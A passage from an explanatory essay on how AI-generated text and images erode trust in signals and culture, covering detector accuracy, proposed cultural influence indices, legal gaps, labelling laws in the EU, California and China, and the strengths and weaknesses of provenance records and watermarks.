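Some effects are too small to notice individually. Suppose the share of people who would believe a genuine phone video falls by one percentage point a year. With polls of 1,000 people, the difference between two polls would clearly exceed chance only after about five years, and by then many other things would have changed too. Liapis and Panagopoulos point out that small changes in language can add up if people keep them. If a chatbot's phrases replaced 3% of a profession's remaining stock phrases each year, hardly anyone would notice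 the change in a single year, but 46% would be gone after 20 years.

Finally, the markers of AI use disappear as models and people adapt. "Delve" had fallen below its expected level in podcasts by 2026. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes a ghostwriter, Sally McGraw, who wrote a sample herself and then heard from her client that several detectors had flagged it. She now avoids em dashes and some words, and occasionally leaves out a comma. Anyone who tracked AI use by counting em dashes would conclude that she was using AI less, though she had never used it for her writing.

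Some AI influence leaves no marker in the text. When someone picks up a phrase from a chatbot and later writes it unaided, a detector that labels the text human-written is correct. Liapis and Panagopoulos add that word counts can't reveal a chatbot's influence if the chatbot supplies phrases people would have chosen anyway. A council might come to rely on AI for every letter it sends, and the letters could still read as they did in 2019.

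### What AI-text detectors can show

AI-text detectors use many features of a text, so they are harder to evade than a count of one word. Some learn to distinguish human from AI writing using large collections of both. Others measure how predictable the words are to a language model, since AI text tends to be more predictable. Both kinds infer a text's origin from its style and have no record of how anyone wrote it.

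The best tools for detecting AI-written text now make few mistakes on clear-cut cases. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose models and specialised detectors on 36,427 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the detector Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One of the researchers works at Pangram.

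Other tests used texts that were harder to detect. The research organisation Epoch AI gave AI models five passages by an author and asked them to imitate the style, then ran the results through three detectors in June 2026. For *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had AI polish published abstracts or write new ones from the articles, then put the texts through a "humaniser", a program that disguises AI writing.

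| Text | Share flagged as AI | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0–0.01% | Desai and colleagues |
| Written by people before 2022 | 0–4% | Epoch AI |
| Fully AI-written | 97% | Desai and colleagues |
| AI-written from a short prompt | 99–100% | Epoch AI |
| AI-written in imitation of an author | 82–90% | Epoch AI |
| Human abstracts that AI polished | 38–80% | Karr and colleagues |
| AI versions of abstracts after disguise | 4% or less | Karr and colleagues |

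A scientist who openly uses AI to polish an abstract is therefore far more likely to be flagged than one who has AI write it and then disguises the result.

AI detectors differ widely in how often they mistake human writing for AI writing. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) summarises research in which open-source detection misclassified up to 78% of human text. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reports that when the Authors Guild tested ten of its own articles from 2020 to 2022, Pangram flagged none and Sidekicker rated all ten as mostly AI-written.

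Researchers often measure the false alarms of AI detectors on old texts, because they can be sure that ChatGPT didn't write them. They can rarely be sure of that for recent texts. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but flagged 15% and 9%, respectively, of those from 2023 to 2025. Some of the recent flags are probably correct and others may be false alarms, but nobody knows how many of each. If people keep picking up habits from chatbots, error rates on old texts will become a worse guide to error rates on new ones.

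### When most of the flags could be wrong

Suppose a magazine receives 10,000 submissions, of which 2% are AI-written, and uses a detector that catches 90% of AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. The detector would flag 180 of the 200 AI-written submissions and 98 of the 9,800 human ones. If an editor rejected all 278, about 35% of the rejected submissions would be human-written, even though the detector's false alarm rate is only 1%.

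The result depends on how common AI writing is. If half of the submissions were AI-written, the same detector would flag 4,500 correctly and 50 falsely. The result depends even more on the false-alarm rate. If 2% of submissions were AI-written and the false-alarm rate were 4%, there would be 392 false flags, more than twice the number of correct ones. At the rates Desai and colleagues measured for Gemini, there would be 194 correct flags and about one false one. So the best tools have largely solved this problem for texts like those in the test, but the editor can't be sure her submissions are like them.

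Detectors are better at estimating the share of AI writing in a large group than at judging one person. The 278 flags are 2.78% of the submissions. If the editor knows the error rates, she can subtract the 1% false-alarm rate from 2.78% and divide the result by 0.89, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. This gives the true share, 2%, but she still wouldn't know which 98 flags were false. If the false-alarm rate for recent writing could be anywhere from 0 to 2%, the true share could be anywhere from 0.9 to 3.1%.

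Even when a detector correctly flags a text as AI-written, that doesn't show that the author lacked knowledge or sincerity. Karr and colleagues describe two students, one who works out her own claims and has AI improve the language, and one who has AI write the whole essay. Detectors often flag both. Some models can now also judge who had the ideas. Desai and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did so with about 97% accuracy in a sample of 860 documents. That could help a teacher tell the two students apart. But a man may sincerely mean an apology that he didn't write, and a student may understand an idea that came from a chatbot, so the teacher still has to ask her to find out what she understands.

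### The argument that cultural change conceals itself

Sahoo argues that people may not recognise a cultural loss if the change has also altered the values they use to judge it. Better detectors would not help with this. Sahoo concludes that consumer boycotts, elections and public consultations can't be relied on to reveal the problem, because they work only if someone objects.

The argument builds on Kulveit and colleagues, who observe that culture shapes people's preferences as well as reflecting them. For example, the modern Western view that individual freedom is central to a good life would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible in many earlier societies. But they draw a milder conclusion, that we can still compare how different cultures affect people's welfare. Their main explanation for why people wouldn't notice and stop a loss of influence is that companies profiting from replacing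 people could use the money to sway governments and public opinion. In that case, people might see what was happening and still fail to prevent it.

AI can plausibly change people's values. People learn values from those around them, and experiments with biased writing assistants have shifted opinions, at least for a short time. It is much less certain that such changes go unnoticed, because people recognise and resent some of AI's influence. McGraw told NPR that she misses her em dash, which she had used for decades. Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, said that AI submissions had brought mistrust into his work. Sahoo's closest precedent is social media, whose ranking programs allegedly radicalised politics and eroded trust within a decade. If so, many people recognised the damage while still using the programs.

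People also overlook a lot, as most players in Yakura and colleagues' picture game did. But someone who picks up "mug" instead of "cup" from a chatbot has not changed her values, and might well object if she learned where the word came from.

It's also hard to say what evidence would count against the argument. A defender can treat complaints about AI's influence as a sign that the change is not yet complete, and a lack of complaints as a sign that it has succeeded. Sahoo's definition makes this easier, since a change qualifies as memetic capture only if people can no longer recognise it. A lack of complaints can't by itself be evidence for the theory, because people also don't complain when nothing is wrong.

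The argument therefore needs support that doesn't depend on whether people object. Researchers could ask a few thousand teenagers what they expect from a friend, give a random half of them an AI companion (a chatbot designed to act as a friend), and ask everyone again a year later. Sahoo's argument would look much stronger if the teenagers with companions had come to expect less of their friends and were content with that, while the others' expectations had not changed. It would look weaker if the expectations of those with companions stayed the same, or if they changed and the teenagers regretted it.

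### What would count as detection

Liapis and Panagopoulos set out conditions that a claim about AI's influence on language should meet. The change must differ from what would have happened without AI, there must be a plausible route from machine output to what people say, and the change must outlast the session in which someone used the tool. A change that was just as large where few people used AI, or that began before people started using it, would count against the claim.

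By these standards, the evidence is good only for single words. Liapis and Panagopoulos find that arguments and framings have so far been studied only in experiments with short sessions, and they find no evidence yet on the concepts people use, such as what a profession counts as "harm" or "consent".

Meeting these conditions would show that something has changed, but to show that something has been lost, researchers also need a standard that they set in advance. This is fairly simple for signals. For example, an employer who has kept old cover letters and performance reviews can check whether cover letters still predict good work. For culture, people would have to say beforehand what they want to keep.

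### Natural experiments around the release of AI tools

A natural experiment uses an event that researchers didn't arrange, such as a product launch, to separate cause from coincidence. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, one day before the deadline for the master's programme that Isley and colleagues studied. Hardly any applicants could have used it that year, so the researchers had three rounds of applications from before ChatGPT and three from after.

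The AI detector GPTZero flagged almost no essays in the first three rounds, which suggests that it produced few false positives on this kind of writing. By 2025, it flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants, although the programme banned AI. Essays improved after 2022, mostly in grammar, style and clarity.

Five admissions officers also rated essays without being told which ones the detector had flagged. Their judgements were better than chance but unreliable. Given one AI-written and one human essay, they would rank the AI-written one as more suspicious about 70% of the time. They gave lower marks to essays they suspected of being AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for measured quality.

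A study like this can reveal a fast change with a known starting date, but it can't show whether the school admitted less able students, because the data end with the admission decision. The comparison also becomes less clear each year as AI use gradually rises and other things change. Isley and colleagues left out the 2025 decisions because the school overhauled its admissions process that year after seeing the study's results.

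Slow changes in how people think would be harder to catch this way. Liapis and Panagopoulos suggest comparing institutions that adopted AI at different times, or comparing those that restrict it with those that require it. That would help with the missing comparison group, as long as people at the institutions that restrict AI don't learn the new habits from everyone else.

### Proposed indices of human influence on culture

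Another approach is to track AI's role in culture year by year. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much widely consumed content AI creates and how common and deep people's relationships with AI systems are. They also want developers to test whether models can sway people's emotions or invent new ideologies, and to monitor how models already in use influence people. Tests before release could reveal what a model is able to do to people, but finding out its actual effects would require monitoring.

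Sahoo proposes a single number, the Cultural Human Influence Index. It is a weighted average of four parts, each between 0 and 1:

- **Production** is the share of people's attention that goes to works not generated by AI.
- **Selection** is the share of decisions about what to show people that a human being meaningfully oversees, weighted by audience.
- **Participation** is the share of social interaction time that people spend with other people instead of AI.
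- **Diversity** is the variety of AI-made culture divided by the variety of human-made culture, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose a country scores 0.8, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.8. With equal weights, its index is 0.7. If participation then falls from 0.9 to 0.8 and diversity rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the index is still 0.7, so the average doesn't show the fall. Sahoo partly avoids this by requiring a review when any part drops by more than a set amount within 12 months. But if that amount were five percentage points, participation could fall by four points a year for ten years without triggering a review.

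The diversity score would rise if human culture became less varied while AI-made culture stayed the same, even though there would be less variety overall. Sahoo acknowledges that the standard would need adjusting in that case. Researchers could instead compare everything with a fixed collection from before 2022, but the collection would become more dated each year, and ordinary changes in taste would start to look like losses.

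Nobody has yet calculated the index for a real country, and parts of it would be hard to calculate. The production score requires someone to decide whether AI generated a song or an article, which is difficult when a person and a machine both worked on it. Sahoo suggests measuring participation by combining surveys with logs from people's devices, and many people would object to that.

Even a perfect measurement of how much people take part in their culture would not show whether they are better off. A man who spends an hour a day with friends scores 1 for participation. If he starts to practise Portuguese with a chatbot for another hour a day, his score falls to 0.5, though he sees his friends as much as before. His score would stay at 1 if he instead saw them half as often and spent the freed time alone.

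## Why this damage is harder to regulate than direct harm

An able applicant who loses jobs because employers no longer trust cover letters has a real grievance, but it would be hard for a lawyer to find anyone to sue or for lawmakers to specify what to forbid.

### What a court looks for

To win a negligence case, people usually have to show that someone owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach injured them. If a garage forgets to tighten a customer's wheel and it comes off on the motorway, all of this is easy to show.

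Under consumer protection law, an American state attorney general can usually sue a company for misleading the public without identifying a customer who was hurt. But there still has to be a company that misled people or treated them unfairly.

Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for different age groups.

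If the allegations are true, the states can point to everything a court looks for. The applicant can't:

| What the law looks for | Suits against OpenAI, as alleged | Cover letters that no longer help employers |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Not to mislead the public about safety | Nobody has a duty to keep letters informative |
| Breach | Presenting an unsafe product as safe | None, since the tool and its use are lawful |
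| Cause | Particular conversations | Millions of letters, none of which made a difference alone |
| Injured party | Users and their families | Applicants who can't tell which jobs they lost |

Even if she had someone to sue, she would have trouble proving her loss. Suppose her chance of getting each job fell from 5% to 4% when employers stopped relying on letters. Over 100 applications, she would get one fewer offer on average. But a civil court usually asks whether the defendant more likely than not caused the loss, and she would almost certainly have been rejected for any single job anyway.

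Lawmakers can act quickly when AI harms identifiable people. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026. The ban also covers systems whose makers could foresee such images and didn't take reasonable steps to prevent them. The text lists the body parts that count and excludes cartoons and medical images. Lawmakers could be this precise because each image shows a person who either consented or didn't. A similar consent rule wouldn't work for AI-written cover letters, because they wrong nobody whose consent the law could require.

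### Why nobody can solve the problem alone

Applicants may all dislike what AI has done to cover letters and still have good reason to use it. Suppose a letter takes $10 worth of time to write by hand and $1 worth with a chatbot. Once most letters come from chatbots, employers stop reading them and set an unpaid test that takes $40 worth of time, so each applicant now spends $41 worth of time instead of $10.

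One applicant can't end the test by going back to writing by hand, because employers react to letters in general. She just pays $50 while the others pay $41. If all the applicants agreed to write by hand, employers might drop the test, but each applicant could then save $9 by breaking the agreement.

Toolmakers are in a similar position. A company whose chatbot refused to write cover letters would lose customers to competitors, and employers would still receive just as many machine-written letters. Governments may hesitate to regulate too. Sahoo points out that strict rules on cultural AI could put a country at a disadvantage while AI-made material kept arriving from abroad.

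The usual remedy for such problems is a rule that binds everyone. Fishing quotas can work because inspectors can weigh the catch at the harbour, but a limit on AI use is harder to enforce because nobody can measure how much of a letter came from a chatbot. The master's programme that Isley and colleagues studied banned AI, but by 2025 a detector still flagged essays from more than half of its applicants.

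Some applicants would also oppose the rule. A nurse who writes slowly but is good at her job may prefer the test, even if it takes longer than writing a letter.

### Harm to society as a whole

The legal scholar Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, argues that the law has trouble with such cases because it mostly relies on individuals to defend their own rights. She distinguishes three kinds of harm, using a biased face-recognition system as an example:

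- **Individual harm** sets back the interests of an identifiable person, such as a Black man whom the system wrongly matches to a suspect.
- **Collective harm** is the sum of such harms to the members of a group, here the people of colour whom the system treats unfairly.
- **Societal harm** sets back an interest that everyone shares. A white neighbour whom the system never scans still has an interest in living in a society that treats people equally.

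Societal harm overlaps with diffuse harm, but "diffuse" refers to how damage builds up from many acts, while "societal" refers to whose interest suffers.

Smuha gives several reasons why individuals rarely challenge societal harm in court. They may not know that an AI system affected them, or be unable to prove it. Their own loss may be too small to justify the cost of a lawsuit. They may also accept a practice because they benefit from it, even if it harms others, as when people let an app collect data that a campaign later uses to manipulate other voters. In addition, so many people and organisations contribute to the damage that none of them feels responsible.

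All of this fits the cover letter, but one part of Smuha's account does not. She defines harm as a *wrongful* setback to an interest, and her main examples all involve conduct that people already recognise as wrong, such as discrimination or the manipulation of voters. Applicants who use a lawful tool to write truthful letters have done nothing wrong. Either the loss of the letter as a signal isn't a harm in her sense, or the definition has to include damage that nobody wrongfully caused.

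### How far the comparison with pollution works

Smuha looks for solutions in environmental law, which had a similar problem. One factory's smoke may do little damage, its effects may take years to appear, and someone who gets sick can seldom prove whose smoke is to blame. European lawmakers therefore stopped relying only on injured individuals to bring claims. Before approving a large project, authorities must have its environmental effects assessed and let the public comment. The European Environment Agency publishes independent information about air, water and wildlife. Under the Aarhus Convention, an international agreement, people can request environmental information from public authorities and challenge unlawful decisions without showing that they suffered harm themselves.

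She proposes similar measures for AI. For example, a city that wanted to use an AI system to help decide welfare claims would have to publish an assessment of the system's effects on democracy and the rule of law, and let residents comment on it. An agency would monitor AI's effects on society, and any resident could go to court if the city skipped a step.

But environmental law also depends on standards. Drinking water in the EU may contain at most 50 milligrams of nitrate per litre, so a laboratory test can show whether a supplier has broken the law. There is no agreed standard for how many regional idioms a healthy culture needs or how alike its songs may be. Regulators also can't assume that less variety is always worse, in the way they know that less nitrate in drinking water is better. When parents stop believing a myth about a vaccine, people's beliefs become less varied, and that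 can be an improvement.

Smuha concedes that AI's effects on society are harder to measure than those of an oil spill. She suggests breaking abstract interests into parts, as the World Justice Project does when it scores countries on the rule of law. This could work well for institutions, since a regulator could check, for example, how long a court takes to answer a complaint. But people disagree about which parts of culture to score.

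Some of her proposals don't need a standard. For example, a company can publish what it knows about its chatbot's influence before anyone agrees how much influence is too much. But the rights she borrows from environmental law mostly apply when a public authority makes a decision, such as approving a motorway. No authority decided that people could write cover letters with chatbots, so there was no decision to comment on or challenge.

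### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act deals with AI-made material mainly in Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026. It sets separate duties for providers (the companies that supply AI systems) and deployers (those who use the systems professionally). The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) summarises these duties and the official guidelines on them.

Providers must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. An AI agent, which acts on someone's behalf, must also disclose whom it represents. Providers must mark AI-made sound, images, video and text in a way that software can detect. They don't have to mark single words, computer code or the results of standard editing such as a grammar check.

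Deployers must visibly label deepfakes, even if they didn't mean to deceive anyone. They must also label AI-written text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a competent person has properly reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A newspaper editor's quick look for spelling mistakes doesn't count as a proper review.

Companies had until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output of systems that were on the market before August, and that grace period has just ended. Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

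The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026). Under the code, providers must offer a tool that detects their marks, in most cases free of charge. Providers don't have to add a watermark (a hidden pattern that software can recognise) to texts shorter than about 150 words.

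These rules would help an employer only a little. An applicant has no duty to label her letter, because it isn't published to inform the public. If a chatbot wrote 400 words for her, the employer might find a watermark, but many application letters are too short to require one. And if every applicant used AI, every letter would carry the same mark, which wouldn't help the employer compare applicants.

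The draft guidelines also leave a gap for people who only share AI-made content that others created. According to Mondaq's account, they are probably not deployers, so the duty to label the content would not apply to them.

The EU has stricter rules for AI systems that sort job applications, because a rejected applicant is an identifiable person whom the system may have treated unfairly. But it has postponed the rules until December 2027.

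The Digital Services Act is the EU law that comes closest to dealing with societal harm. Only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks to elections, public debate and public health. They must then take reasonable steps to reduce these risks and pay for an independent audit. When an AI system is part of such a platform, the platform's risk assessment is also the starting point for checking the AI system.

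A regulator could use this law to question a ranking program that spreads AI-made rumours, even if each post is legal. But platforms assess their own risks first, and the law gives no figure for how much damage to public debate is too much.

**California's AI Transparency Act** applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. A 2025 amendment moved its start to 2 August 2026. These companies must embed hidden information about origin in AI-made images, video and sound, offer users a visible label, and provide a free detection tool. The law doesn't cover text, so it leaves out letters, essays and comments on regulations. It also exempts services that offer only films, games or similar material that users didn't make.

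China's labelling measures have applied since 1 September 2025 and cover text. Providers must add hidden labels to AI-made files and, for many kinds of content, visible labels. People who post AI-made material must declare it. Platforms must check for hidden labels and mark posts as AI-made, possibly AI-made or suspected AI-made, depending on the evidence. A provider can leave out the visible label if a user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling, but it must keep a record for at least six months.

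The four laws differ in which kinds of damage they can address:

| Law | Deception | Loss of information in signals | Influence on culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50 | Yes | Slightly, if marks survive in longer texts | No |
| Digital Services Act | Yes, on very large services | Only where it creates a wider risk, such as to elections | Partly, through ranking programs |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Yes, except in text | Hardly | No |
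| China's labelling measures | Yes | Slightly, for posts on platforms | Not through labels |

Heidi Lund, a trade adviser at Sweden's National Board of Trade, argues in *Collective Societal Risks* that EU rules focus on technical risks, illegal content and individual harm, and therefore miss the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues find the same gap in the Council of Europe's AI treaty and in the voluntary risk framework that many American organisations use.

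### What labels do to readers

Most of these laws rely on labels or marks. Labels could backfire by making people doubt true material or trust anything unlabeled.

In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (2025), published by a research centre at the University of Warwick, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues showed 2,870 British adults an article about protests in California from *The Conversation*, a news site that academics write for. Some saw the original agency photograph, with or without its usual credit. Others saw a closely matched AI image, with or without a label saying that AI had made it. Participants then chose whether they wanted the site's newsletter and said whether they thought AI had made the picture.

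| Picture | Thought AI had made it | Wanted the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Real photograph, with credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI image, labelled | 51.6% | 37.2% |

Nearly half of the people who saw the real photograph without a credit thought it was AI-made, about the same share as for the unlabelled AI image. Only about half of those who saw the AI image with a label recognised it as AI-made, though participants spent more than 90 seconds on the page on average. Demand for the newsletter did not clearly differ between the groups, although the study could have missed a difference of a few percentage points.

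People's reactions were more closely linked to their beliefs about the picture than to which picture they saw. Those who thought it was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, even if they had seen the real photograph. They also thought less of the site. This doesn't prove the belief put them off, because the researchers did not randomly assign beliefs. People who already distrusted the site may have been more likely to call its photograph fake. An analysis that used only the differences created by random assignment supported an effect on opinions of the site but was inconclusive about the newsletter.

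Labels can also make people doubt true content. Adena and colleagues cite research by Altay and Gilardi, who found that people were more sceptical of headlines labelled "AI-generated", even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. Readers seemed to assume that AI had done all the work. One participant in the British experiment similarly concluded from the picture's label that AI had written the whole article, although the text was an ordinary *Conversation* article.

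It is less clear whether unlabelled AI material gets more credit than it deserves. Adena and colleagues report that an AI image raised demand for the newsletter by about 10 percentage points among people who misjudged where the picture came from. But this compares people who mistook an AI image for a photograph with people who mistook a photograph for an AI image. Among people who believed their picture was a real photograph, demand was about the same whether or not they were right, so an undetected AI image earned about the same trust as a photograph.

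Each participant saw only one picture, so the experiment couldn't show whether labels on some pictures make people trust the others more. Pennycook and colleagues found a similar effect with fact-checkers' warnings in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020). When some false headlines carried a warning, people were more likely to believe false headlines without one.

Trusting unlabelled pictures could be a mistake even if most people obeyed a labelling law. Suppose a reader sees 100 pictures. AI made 20 of them, and 5 of those 20 are meant to deceive. If honest users label the other 15 and the deceivers label nothing, 85 pictures have no label. AI made only 5.9% of these, compared with 20% of all 100, so the reader may trust them more. But the share meant to deceive her is also 5.9%, slightly higher than the 5% among all 100.

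### The case against regulating culture

Labels at least leave people free to say what they like. A law meant to preserve variety or limit AI's influence on taste would have to restrict some of that freedom, and critics have good reason to worry about who would enforce it.

Laws against false information show how quickly such powers can spread. *Lawful but Awful* (Chesterman, 2025) surveyed the 193 UN member states and found that 37 had such laws in 2016 and 102 did in 2023. Less free and poorer countries tended to adopt them first, most often in the name of national security, but the number is now growing fastest in the West. The survey covers what the laws say, not how governments use them.

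Even well-meaning officials can define deceptive content too broadly. Singapore's Media Literacy Council once listed satire as an example of fake news in a public education campaign, and had to correct itself. In 2024, a US federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes because it probably violated the right to free speech. The plaintiff in the case, *Kohls v. Bonta*, had made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement with an imitation of her voice.

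In those cases, officials could at least ask whether a statement was false. Chesterman sorts harmful information by whether it is true and whether the person sharing it means harm. This scheme has no name for true information shared without ill will, such as an honest AI-written letter. An official who wanted to restrict such letters, or songs that sound too alike, would have to decide what people ought to write or enjoy.

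Some governments already regulate AI's cultural influence. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, for example, require providers to uphold "core socialist values". This gives the state more control over what people read without protecting the diversity of their views.

Complicated rules can also help the largest companies, which can afford lawyers and audits. If a new chatbot needed official approval, a start-up might run out of money while it waited. The European marking rules don't seem to have deterred small firms, but signing a code on labels costs much less than proving that a product is good for culture. According to the European Commission, about half of the roughly 190 organisations that had signed the code by the end of July were small and recent companies.

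These objections apply fully to proposals that set targets for culture, but less to Smuha's proposals for monitoring and public assessments, because publishing facts about AI's influence doesn't require anyone to change what they write.

### Diversity floors and citizen assemblies

Sahoo proposes that permanent citizens' assemblies set the targets, accepting that neither ministers nor experts should do so alone. Organisers would choose members by lot, reserve seats for groups such as Indigenous peoples and linguistic minorities, and give the assemblies independent advisers. Regulators would have to follow the assemblies' decisions, though courts could overturn any that violated fundamental rights.

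An assembly could set a diversity floor, a minimum level of variety in what AI systems produce compared with what people produce. Sahoo measures variety by Shannon entropy, which is highest when works are spread evenly across categories. Suppose a country's human musicians sing equally often in four languages, which gives an entropy of 2. If 70% of AI-made songs are in one language and 10% are in each of the others, their entropy is 1.36. Dividing 1.36 by 2 gives a score of 0.68, so the AI companies would not meet a floor of 0.8.

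They could pass by making 55% of the songs in the main language and 15% in each of the others, which gives a score of 0.85. But the formula counts what AI systems produce, so they would pass even if nobody played the extra songs. The result also depends on who draws up the categories. If the main language has two dialects and AI systems use only one, a score based on four languages would miss the loss of the other.

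Sahoo also wants developers to show that new types of cultural AI are safe for culture and get approval before anyone can use them. This responds to a real problem, since social media spread long before governments understood its effects. Sahoo's proof that a new type of system does no cultural damage during the review holds only because nobody can use the system yet, which also means it does no good. A speaker of a minority language might wait a year for a chatbot that could help her children learn it.

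The proposal looks more practical when Sahoo applies it to AI companions. An assembly could forbid companies from exploiting loneliness to keep people talking, or require a chatbot to suggest human help to a user who has become dependent on it. Like existing consumer law, such rules concern how a company treats its customers, and a regulator could enforce them without deciding which songs or opinions a country needs.

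Sahoo acknowledges that organised groups could capture an assembly, and that asking for "the values" of a community may freeze a culture whose members disagree and change their minds. A community could also choose more AI. If a town's residents deliberated for months and then voted to let a machine write all their carnival songs, the town would lose some of the human influence Sahoo wants to protect. Sahoo thinks the authorities would have to respect the vote while making sure the residents could later reverse it.

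## How institutions try to make signals reliable again

Employers can stop relying on cover letters without a new law. To get better evidence, they can check where a document came from, check who sent it, make applying take effort again, or ask someone whose reputation would suffer if they gave a misleading answer. Journals, universities, courts and newsrooms have the same options.

### Signed records of a file's origin

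Provenance records show where a file came from and how it was changed. The best-known standard for them comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Meta and Microsoft. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), its records should help people quickly find out who created a file, whether they used AI, and whether anyone edited it afterwards.

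Suppose the bystander who films the mayor taking an envelope has a phone that supports the standard:

1. The phone writes a record with details such as the time and the type of device.
2. It calculates a hash, a short code derived from the video's data, and adds it to the record. If anyone changed the video, the new data would give a different code.
3. It signs the record with a secret key. A certificate links that key to the phone's maker.
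4. A viewer's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature and certificate. If someone has altered the video or the record, the check should fail.

If forgers couldn't get a valid signature, the resident could give this video almost as much weight as she would have before fakes became easy to make. But a valid signature shows only who made the statements in the record, not that they are true. The Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) stresses that people still have to decide whether to trust the signer.

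Forgers can also deceive the device. *Signing Right Away* (2025) points out that signing software on an insecure device will sign any data it receives, so a forger can get a real signature by feeding the phone a fake video in place of the camera's picture. Genuine footage can mislead people too. During recent school protests in France, people shared real footage of unrelated riots to blame particular ethnic groups for violence, according to European Law Blog's *Full Steam Ahead, But Towards What?* (2026).

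A reliable date would expose that trick, but dates are one of the standard's weak points. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) replaced a file's timestamp without the checking software detecting the change. They could also change the location in a picture from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, because the phone left the location outside the signed part of the file.

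In another example, a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-made image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but one checking tool still reported the signature as valid while another reported it as invalid. Genuine files can also fail the check. An image from a pilot project run by Arizona's secretary of state passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, though nobody had changed it.

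Golaszewski and colleagues think such flaws can be fixed, and a January 2026 version of the standard includes some of their suggestions. They advise against relying on the standard yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

A more ordinary problem is that records get lost. A screenshot, for example, creates a new file without the old record. Even when the record survives, a website may not show it. The publication Indicator posted more than 200 AI-made images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label such material. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

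Some of the failures came from poor coordination between companies. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, reports that in this March 2026 audit, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. But LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not recognise some images from Meta's AI that Instagram recognised.

### Watermarks in pictures

A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the picture. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the one Google uses. After an AI system makes an image, a program changes the pixels too slightly for people to notice. A second program can detect the pattern of changes without seeing the original image.

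In Google's own tests, a version of SynthID for partner companies detected 99.72% of watermarked images after a range of alterations and wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked ones (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). After US senator Mitch McConnell went to hospital in June 2026, a fake picture of him spread online. People had shared it as screenshots on several platforms, but the SynthID watermark survived and exposed the fake (The Next Web, 2026, *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*).

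Heavier changes to an AI image can keep detectors from recognizing it. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) found that Google's detector missed an AI image when checking a photo of it on a screen. It also cites a Reuters test in which Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped. In July 2026, the fact-checkers at Lead Stories (2026) noticed that when a user checked several files in one chat, Google's Gemini chatbot repeated the result for the first file. Google said it had fixed the fault.

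Since October 2026, anyone who signs in has been able to use Google's detector, but it recognises watermarks only from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. A careful forger will use another company's tool. Suppose a resident is 53% sure that the mayor's video is genuine, and only one fake in ten has a watermark that the detector can find. If the detector finds no watermark, she should raise her confidence to just 56%.

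A detected watermark can also mislead people, because SynthID marks pictures edited with AI as well as those made by AI. Someone who wanted to discredit a genuine photograph could make a trivial AI edit and share the marked copy. Young and colleagues call this a reversal attack, since it makes authentic material look synthetic. They also warn that a public detector lets forgers keep altering a fake and testing it until the watermark disappears. Google limits daily checks and forbids automated ones.

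Signed records and watermarks can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. If a screenshot has removed the signed record, a watermark that contains an identification number can help software find the record again. Young and colleagues consider this combination the most promising, provided the device that signs the record is secure. But the two can also indicate different origins for the same file, a conflict that *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) examines.

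### Watermarks in text

A watermark in text has to be in the choice of words, because text has no pixels to adjust. Hindustan Times' *Watermarking AI-generated text is getting easier* credits the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then at OpenAI, with proposing such a method in 2022.

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing among possible next words. In a simple kind of watermark, a secret key divides these words into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. The division changes from word to word, so readers notice nothing. Someone with the key can count the favoured words, which should make up only about half of a text written by a person.

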